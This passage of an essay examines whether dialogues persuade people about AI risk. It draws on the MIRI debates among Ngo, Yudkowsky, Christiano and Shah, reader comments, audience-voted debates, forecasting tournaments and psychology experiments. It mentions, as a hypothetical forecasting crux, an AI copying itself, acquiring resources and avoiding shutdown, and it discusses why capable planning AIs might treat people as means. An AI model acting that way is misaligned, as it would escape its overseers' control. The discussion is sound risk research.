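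Ngo also changed his mind about Yudkowsky. He decided he had underestimated how far Yudkowsky's position rests on a few deep abstractions that fit together, so that nobody can really separate its claims about intelligence from those about agency or self-improvement. Yudkowsky keeps trying to explain the underlying intuitions, but people pick up only the point he is explaining and miss the rest. Ngo's example was the utility functions of expected utility theory. He, Shah and others had tried hard to work out what specific argument Yudkowsky was making with them, and had basically failed. Ngo concluded that there was no precise argument, and now thought Yudkowsky was using utility functions to point toward a later theory that nobody has written down yet.

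This reading is more sympathetic than Ngo's complaint in September about advance predictions, but it is no easier to test. Scientists sometimes have good intuitions about a theory that doesn't exist yet, but someone who is mistaken can also believe they have them.

Ngo also told Filan that he and Yudkowsky agree much more than the debate suggests. He accepted that something about intelligence is fundamentally dangerous. An obedient AI has to plan intermediate steps, and its makers want it to treat everything except people as a possible means to its goal. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was "totally right" that this exception becomes less natural as the AI's ability to plan grows.

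He doubted that the same holds for systems only somewhat better than humans. As in September, he pointed out that evolution had not specialized people for mathematics, so AIs might surpass us at useful research before they surpass us at gathering resources and fighting. He now also suggested that "pivotal act" was a bit of a misnomer for the world recognizing a problem and handling it.

Ngo hadn't moved toward Yudkowsky on AI timelines either. About four months after Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Ngo still deferred to the forecast to a significant extent and called it "a pretty solid baseline".

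### Changes that would have made no difference

Suppose one of them had been persuaded of something. A reader in the closing discussion asked alignment researchers how much their work would change if they learned that various quantities were half or twice what they thought. MIRI published the answers of a respondent who refers to himself as Rohin, which is Shah's first name:

| What he imagines learning | Effect on his work |
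|---|---|
| Peak economic growth will be half as fast | None |
| AI will arrive in half the time | Probably not much |
| AI will take twice as long to arrive | Perhaps more unusual alignment theory |
| Power will be much more concentrated | Not much, but more time spent predicting which company gets there first |
| Misalignment will cost half as much | None |

On the last point, he reasoned that if a 10% chance of extinction fell to 5%, he would keep working on the same alignment problems, because the relative chances of different failures would be unchanged. He would switch only if the chance of extinction fell to zero.

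People who argue about AI risk often compare their probabilities of doom, but Shah could have doubled or halved his without changing his day-to-day work. Another participant listed some of the disagreements that do affect daily work, including whether AGI will be a scaled-up version of present systems, whether a dangerous accident would help or hurt, and how secretive researchers should be.

Christiano, if the attribution is right, guessed why Yudkowsky's arguments failed to persuade people. Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across nearly all possible futures. When somebody describes a hopeful scenario, he calls it improbable because it violates one of them. The other person thinks the scenario is improbable only in the way that every detailed story is. Asking for more detail doesn't help, because added details make the story less likely on either view.

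Yudkowsky had a different explanation. He told Ngo that to understand utility, people might have to do homework, such as working out several dozen times how to extract money from an agent whose choices are inconsistent. He said he would foresee how the exercises would change his mind and change it right away. He complained that others insist on learning things the hard way and then act surprised.

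The rule behind this is sound. A person's present belief should equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts a catastrophe at 20%, and thinks a certain test has an even chance of raising that estimate to 30%, should expect it to fall to 10% otherwise. If they expect every possible result to raise their estimate, their current estimate is too low.

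A reader asked how anybody could be in that position, and the reply was a household example. A person vaguely imagines that one of their siblings will take out the trash today, then remembers that Alice is away, Bob never does it and Carol is busy. If that list of siblings is complete, they can conclude that nobody will. The reader answered that the hard part is then knowing the list is complete, and that updating is easy. A similar problem separated Ngo from Yudkowsky. Ngo assigned some probability to possibilities that nobody had listed, and no amount of studying the listed ones would have removed it.

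### What readers reported

Readers who commented on the MIRI logs are a self-selected sample. They read a very long text, cared enough to reply, and mostly belonged to a forum that Yudkowsky founded. One commenter on the log about Christiano's essay described the filter as reading the third post in a series from start to end, looking at the comments and clicking the links in them. The comments can show that some readers changed their minds, and how, but not how many did.

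One reader publicly changed their mind in the comments on the first Ngo log. They understood why somebody might run a powerful planning AI carelessly, but not why there was no easy way to run it safely. If developers reward a system for competent answers that they can check, its competence carries over to questions they can't check. The reader asked why good values shouldn't carry over too.

Another commenter answered that almost any sufficiently complex long-term reward makes a system more competent, but the vast majority don't make it want what people want. The reader then thought of cases that fit this claim. Humans who gained power over their surroundings began pursuing things that evolution never favored, and individuals who gain power over others often abandon their society's values. Unable to find a natural counterexample, the reader wrote, "I'm updating toward your view on this."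 Yudkowsky's log had set out the conclusion at length, but the reader found it convincing only after a stranger answered their objection.

Yudkowsky had granted Ngo that a superhuman theorem-prover might be fairly safe, but had said that it could not save the world. In the closing discussion, a reader asked why people couldn't state the alignment problem itself as a theorem and have the machine prove it. This question, which Ngo had not pressed in September, challenges what looks like the weakest step in Yudkowsky's case.

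Yudkowsky replied that if humans could state such a theorem, they would be far closer to survival than they are. The reader was still confused, so another respondent explained the problem with the idea. Suppose the theorem says that a certain program picks the best action when given a correct description of how actions lead to outcomes and how good those outcomes are. That program already exists, at least in mathematics, since it just takes the maximum. Nearly all the difficulty is in the description, which has to be accurate, be coarse enough to compute with, and assign the right value to every outcome. Anyone who could write it would already have solved most of alignment and would hardly need the theorem.

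The reader accepted this and said their way of thinking about the matter had been unproductive. They then asked the more modest question of whether a proof search could at least produce an AI that reliably pursues whatever goal its makers choose, even a disastrous one. The reader gave up the part that had failed and kept the rest, as a questioner should in a live exchange.

Other readers came away less sure of what they knew. One was no longer sure they understood "corrigibility", and the replies offered several definitions from different researchers. Another, after finishing the whole series, felt as if the experts had been talking past each other, and the frustration made them want to publish more and ask more questions.

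A reader who had helped edit an early version of the first log reviewed it on LessWrong more than a year later and called it perhaps the best of the dialogues. To the reviewer, the arguments seemed important and obviously right, but "kind of closed off". If they are correct, much of what people call alignment research no longer looks useful, and it isn't clear what anybody should do instead. Many people's jobs and funding also depend on the arguments being false. The reviewer had spent two years supporting that community and now thought that support had mostly made the world worse. They called it one of the biggest mistakes of their life and believed they would have avoided it by engaging more closely with the dialogues.

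This reader agreed with the arguments from the start and even worked on the text, but still took over a year to act on them. The reviewer partly blamed the form of the dialogues. Nearly all of them are about the question "why not X?", and the reviewer wanted some in which people who already accept the pessimistic case argue about what to do next.

Somebody replied that they had come to believe the opposite. They thought GPT models proved that a system can be quite intelligent without pursuing its own goals, and that this removed much of the danger Yudkowsky described. They still worried that companies would turn such systems into agents, because waiting for a human makes a tool slower.

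In the comments on the log about Christiano's essay, one reader said they had expected the conversation to polarize people but leave the average view about the same, perhaps slightly closer to Christiano's. Another asked why anyone would move toward Christiano when he had made almost no arguments and had spent his time looking for a bet.

### Audiences that voted

Some live debates poll the audience before and after, and the side that gains more wins. Hanson and Yudkowsky took part in one in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. They debated whether the first to set off an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Yudkowsky said yes. Hanson reported the votes on Overcoming Bias:

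| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 45 | 32 |
| Hanson | 40 | 33 |

Hanson won by losing fewer supporters than his opponent. The clearest effect of the debate was a drop in their combined support, from 85 to 65. Hanson made little of his victory. He had also gained votes in an earlier debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, and he remarked that contrarians usually win such contests.

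In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand. That share fell by only a few percentage points afterward, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

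The side that starts behind has an advantage under this rule. Suppose both sides argue equally well, and one person in ten on each side switches. If the vote starts at 67% to 33%, the larger side loses 6.7 points and gains 3.3, which leaves it at 63.6%. The Toronto result is about what we would expect if both sides had argued equally well. If a fraction *q* of each side switches and the larger side starts with a share *s*, that side loses *q*(2*s* − 1). The loss is zero when the audience is evenly split and grows as the split becomes more lopsided.

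Audiences have usually heard the popular side's arguments already, so the other side can offer more that is new to them. Anyone who wants their side to win can vote against it before the debate and for it afterward.

Within these limits, votes can still show what kind of debating works. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (2016), Justine Zhang and colleagues studied transcripts of more than a hundred public debates from the American series Intelligence Squared. They identified each side's talking points from the words it used much more than its opponents did in the opening speeches, then counted how often each side returned to its own points and took up the other side's during the discussion. Winning teams tended to pursue their opponents' points more than losing teams did, and to return to their own less.

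The finding is a correlation, and a team with a strong case may find it easier to attack the other side's. It does fit the two readers above who changed their minds, since both did so after somebody addressed their particular question. An author can have an invented character address particular objections too, but only those the author has thought of.

### Months of structured disagreement

One evening of onstage debate may be too short to change anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, has given people much longer to debate.

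In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks. They forecast alone, then in teams, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Each group knew what the other believed and had read its reasons. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the report on the tournament, identified why both groups had been so unmoved as the most pressing question for future work.

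The follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024), addressed that question through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 people worried about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the two groups read each other's recommended material, talked online and on calls, and wrote forecasts. The skeptics spent roughly 80 hours each and the worried group about 30.

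The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%. The skeptics' median rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%. The researchers concluded that neither group had moved substantially toward the other. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the worried group were right as if it were wrong, which a reading list is unlikely to provide.

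The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their long-run forecasts the most. One was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one. Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent hours failing to find a near-term bet that would separate their views. The 22 participants, with researchers helping them, did only a little better.

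The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, which included a collapse in population or widespread misery. The skeptics' median estimate was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. Most of the skeptics did not think AI was harmless. They expected slower change than the worried group did, and they thought extinction in particular was hard to bring about. An invented skeptic who doubts that AI will ever amount to much would misrepresent them.

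In 2025, the institute assessed the shorter-range forecasts from the 2022 tournament that had come due and found that both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. The experts' figure was about the same as that of Christiano, who lost his bet.

The assessment found no clear relationship, across participants, between accuracy on the questions that had come due and beliefs about the long-run danger. A skeptical superforecaster who was wrong about the olympiad could therefore accept the result, expect faster progress in mathematics, and barely change their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100.

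## Experiments on dialogue as a written form

The forecasters who spent eight weeks on each other's arguments and the readers who commented on MIRI's logs had all volunteered. To measure how a dialogue affects people, researchers have to randomly assign some people to a dialogue and others to something else. Psychologists have done this with students who write dialogues, students who watch them, and readers of persuasive messages that mention the other side.

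### Writing both sides

Zavala and Kuhn (2017), in *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, gave 60 American undergraduates a sheet about two candidates for mayor of a troubled city. It listed the city's problems, such as high rents and teen crime, and each candidate's promises. Half the students wrote an essay on the candidates' merits. The others wrote a script in which two television commentators argue about them. The researchers told these students that the commentators were evenly matched experts and asked for the best-argued debate they could write.

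The dialogues contained 9.3 ideas on average and the essays 6.7, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations (*d* = 0.70), which psychologists usually consider fairly large. Of the 30 dialogue writers, 25 compared the candidates on several matters at once, but 9 of the 30 essay writers did.

An argument between two advocates almost has to contain comparisons, so the next task is better evidence of what the students had learned. Everyone wrote a short television talk in favor of the candidate they preferred. The two groups' talks were about equally long, but 60% of the essay writers made at least one unsupported claim, compared with 20% of the dialogue writers. One student praised a candidate, Cruz, as reliable, trustworthy and organized, although the sheet contained no information about her character. A student in the dialogue group argued that Cruz's plan to raise teachers' pay would do more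 for schools than her opponent's new curriculum.

Zavala and Kuhn report that the odds of mentioning a candidate's proposal were about 26 times higher in the dialogue group. This figure makes the effect sound larger than it was because it compares proposals with unsupported claims, so it rises when a group makes fewer unsupported claims. Dialogue writers mentioned proposals only about 1.6 times as often as essay writers, but they made unsupported claims about a fifth as often, which accounts for most of the ratio.

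The students also heard two historians' conflicting accounts of an invented war and explained why the accounts differed. Eight essay writers but no dialogue writers treated history as a set of facts that could be known with certainty. Nobody had tested the students beforehand, and the effect may not last. Zavala and Kuhn also acknowledge that the dialogue task may simply have been more engaging.

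The experiment supports the idea that authors benefit from writing an opponent, but the researchers supplied the opponent's case, so the students never had to find objections themselves, as an author who invents a skeptic must. The researchers also told the students to make the speakers equally good, a standard that Yudkowsky's OpenPhil comes much closer to meeting than his Alfonso. Writing OpenPhil's part made Yudkowsky notice that two of his claims did not fit together, which is roughly the benefit that Zavala and Kuhn attribute to switching repeatedly between two points of view.

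They call an imagined opponent "a less desirable but still productive substitute" for a real one. Their evidence for real opponents includes an earlier study by Kuhn and a colleague, in which middle-school students argued with classmates over several years. These students later wrote better essays than a group that had spent as much time on class discussion and essay writing. Neither study directly compared imagined opponents with real ones.

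### Watching somebody be wrong

Most people encounter dialogues as readers or viewers. *Saying the wrong thing*, by Muller, Bewes and colleagues, reports a 2008 experiment with first-year physics students at the University of Sydney. Each student answered 26 questions about Newton's laws, watched one of four videos online, and answered the same questions again. The researchers analyzed 364 of the 678 students who took part, leaving out those who did not finish, rushed the test, watched more than one video, or already knew nearly all the answers.

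| Video | Length | Includes common mistakes | Average gain in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lecture | 7 minutes | No | 1.8 |
| Lecture with extra facts | 11 minutes | No | 2.4 |
| Lecture that describes and corrects mistakes | 10 minutes | Yes | 4.4 |
| Dialogue between a tutor and a mistaken student | 11 minutes | Yes | 4.8 |

Compared with the short lecture, the lecture that corrected mistakes had an effect of 0.79 standard deviations and the dialogue 0.83. The lecture with extra facts was as long as the dialogue, so longer viewing time alone does not explain the dialogue's effect.

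In the dialogue, a student says that a juggler's hand gives a ball an upward force that fades until gravity overcomes it. The tutor asks why the ball does not stay at the top if the forces balance there. The student admits to missing something, and the tutor asks whether a hand can push a ball it no longer touches. In the lecture, a single speaker describes the same belief and explains that the hand stops pushing when the ball leaves it.

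The second voice therefore added only 0.4 of a mark, which could easily be chance. The improvement came from mentioning the mistake. If the same is true of arguments about AI, a plain essay that states an objection fairly and answers it might work about as well as a dialogue. At least one reader of *The Rocket Alignment Problem* preferred a direct explanation.

Muller and colleagues also knew which mistakes to include. Physics teachers had been documenting them for decades, and parts of the script came from interviews with a real student. Yudkowsky had no such list when he wrote Alfonso, who never raises several of the objections that Gates later heard most often from AI researchers. Muller's students were also learning Newton's laws, which are well established, so a higher score meant that a student was closer to the truth. The experiment does not show whether a dialogue would teach something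 false just as well.

Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian (2017), in *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos*, examined unscripted videos. In the original experiment, five tutors each taught real students about diffusion, the way dye spreads through water, and also recorded lectures on the same material. Forty other undergraduates watched the videos in pairs and filled in a workbook together. Half watched the tutoring and half watched the lectures.

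On the 11 questions that required students to apply the idea to unfamiliar cases, those who watched tutoring improved by 1.08 standard deviations. Those who watched lectures improved by 0.36, which was not statistically significant. The paper gives the difference between the groups as 0.07, but this must be a misprint, because the test result printed beside it corresponds to about 0.65. The test also treats the 40 viewers as independent, although they worked in pairs, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

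Chi and colleagues then looked for what had made the tutoring videos better. They counted the tutors' questions, corrections and gestures, the ideas the tutors covered, and the students' mistakes, comments and questions. None of these counts predicted how much the viewers learned. But only ten pairs watched tutoring, so most of the correlations had to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

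The clearest difference was in the viewers' behavior. Those watching tutoring made 45 relevant comments each, against 28 for those watching lectures, and solved twice as many workbook problems together. Pairs that commented more tended to learn more. Chi and colleagues conclude that a dialogue helps mainly by getting its audience to think and talk. Someone reading an invented dialogue alone has nobody to talk to, although the researchers cite other experiments, including the one in Sydney, in which people without a partner still learned more from dialogues.

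The advantage of dialogue does not always appear. *Failure to replicate using dialogue videos in learning* reports that in a real biology course, students who watched dialogues learned no more than those who watched lectures. The abstract contrasts this result with earlier laboratory studies, but the Sydney students were also taking a real course, so the setting cannot be the whole explanation. Among other causes, the researchers suspected their choice of students to appear in the videos.

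### Raising objections and answering them

Physics students mostly want to learn physics, whereas a reader of an argument about AI risk may want to resist it. Research on persuasion comes closer to that situation. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), a conference paper, summarizes a 1999 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. The studies compared messages that ignore the other side with two kinds that mention it:

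| Message | Studies | Effect compared with ignoring the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Raises objections and refutes them | 42 | *r* = 0.08 |
| Raises objections without refuting them | 65 | *r* = −0.05 |

Here *r* is the correlation between the kind of message people get and how much it persuades them. Suppose 100 people read one version of a message, another 100 read a second version, and half of the 200 end up agreeing. If *r* is 0.08, about 54 readers of the first version and 46 of the second agree. If *r* is −0.05, about 47 or 48 readers of the first version and 52 or 53 of the second agree.

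These figures suggest that an invented dialogue can persuade even when its skeptic is weak. The comparison is with a message that never mentions objections, and the writer chooses which objections to answer. Readers who have no better objection in mind cannot see that the skeptic left one out, so they see only an author who considered the other side and had a reply. Answering a few easy objections may therefore be enough to produce the small advantage that O'Keefe found.

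The experiments also suggest that authors who only want to persuade should cut any objection they can't answer. Yudkowsky left one in when he admitted that he could not predict OpenPhil's reply about the halving time. Judging by the average, such honesty makes an author only slightly less persuasive.

However, the averages are a poor guide to any particular text. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face, using 1,149 studies with about 280,000 participants. For messages that mention the other side, it used the results O'Keefe had collected in 1999. Combining both kinds gave an *r* of −0.002 from 107 comparisons. The two effects in the table nearly cancel (42 × 0.08 = 3.36 and 65 × 0.05 = 3.25).

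O'Keefe and Hoeken also estimated where the result of the next similar study would probably fall. For messages that mention the other side, the range was −0.28 to 0.27, so such a message could do noticeably better or worse than one that ignores the other side. This range covers both messages that refute objections and messages that only mention them, and refutation alone might give more consistent results. But specifying one condition, such as the type of audience, seldom helped. In 90 of 93 such cases, the range still included both positive and negative values.

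A small difference between two versions of a message doesn't show that persuasive messages don't work, because both versions may have persuaded many people. Someone deciding whether to write an essay or a dialogue should probably worry more about the arguments than the form.

### Readers with objections of their own

The same review found a larger effect for argument strength. Strong arguments worked better than weak ones (*r* = 0.19, from 13 comparisons with 1,684 people), though here too the next study could find the opposite. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* adds that strength matters more when people examine a message closely. They do so more when the subject affects them personally, and their knowledge of it also makes a difference.

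A weak skeptic is therefore likely to hurt an author's case least with newcomers who read quickly. Experts who read closely are more likely to notice that the author has answered only the easy objections. This could explain why people reacted so differently to *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, but this is a guess, because nobody measured how closely they read it.

Indirect evidence comes from *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 results from 6,878 people on messages that correct false information. The corrections had a large effect, between 1.14 and 1.33 standard deviations, but much of the false belief remained. The corrections worked less well when people had come up with reasons to support the false information. This suggests that an invented dialogue will be less persuasive to skeptics who have already worked out why they doubt the author than to those who have only heard the author's conclusion.

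The comparison is imperfect because these studies dealt with claims known to be false. A skeptic about AI risk may be right, in which case resisting a dialogue is not a failure to learn. The people in these studies also needed only reasons of their own, even bad ones. The finding doesn't show what happens when a reader knows a better objection than the one the author answered, as Ngo and Christiano did whenever Yudkowsky answered Simplicio.

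### What a test on AI risk would need

None of these studies compares an invented dialogue with the transcript of a real argument, and their subjects have little to do with AI risk. Gates's interviews were about AI risk, but everyone heard the same two arguments from the same interviewer, so the interviews cannot show whether another form would have persuaded more or fewer people.

A fair comparison would have to use the same arguments in each form. Muller and colleagues checked that all four of their videos contained the same correct physics. The MIRI conversations and *The Rocket Alignment Problem* also differ in length, subject and difficulty, so giving one to each group would reveal little about the effect of form. A researcher could take one stretch of a log, such as Ngo's questions about theorem-provers, and rewrite the same points as an invented dialogue and as an essay. Each reader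 would get one of the three versions and estimate the risk from AI before and after reading it.

The researcher should then show everyone a strong objection that the text left out and ask again. An invented dialogue with a weak skeptic may do well on the first measurement and badly on the second, so it would look like a success if the researcher measured only once.

Such an experiment would need about 1,200 readers, 600 for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *r* = 0.08 between the versions. With 60 people, as in Zavala and Kuhn's experiment, it would probably detect only a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more.

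It would also be hard to say which result was better. Muller and colleagues could mark answers about a juggler's ball right or wrong, but nobody can do that with a reader's estimate of AI risk. A researcher could instead give readers an ideological Turing test, judged by people from each side, which a reader could pass without agreeing with either.
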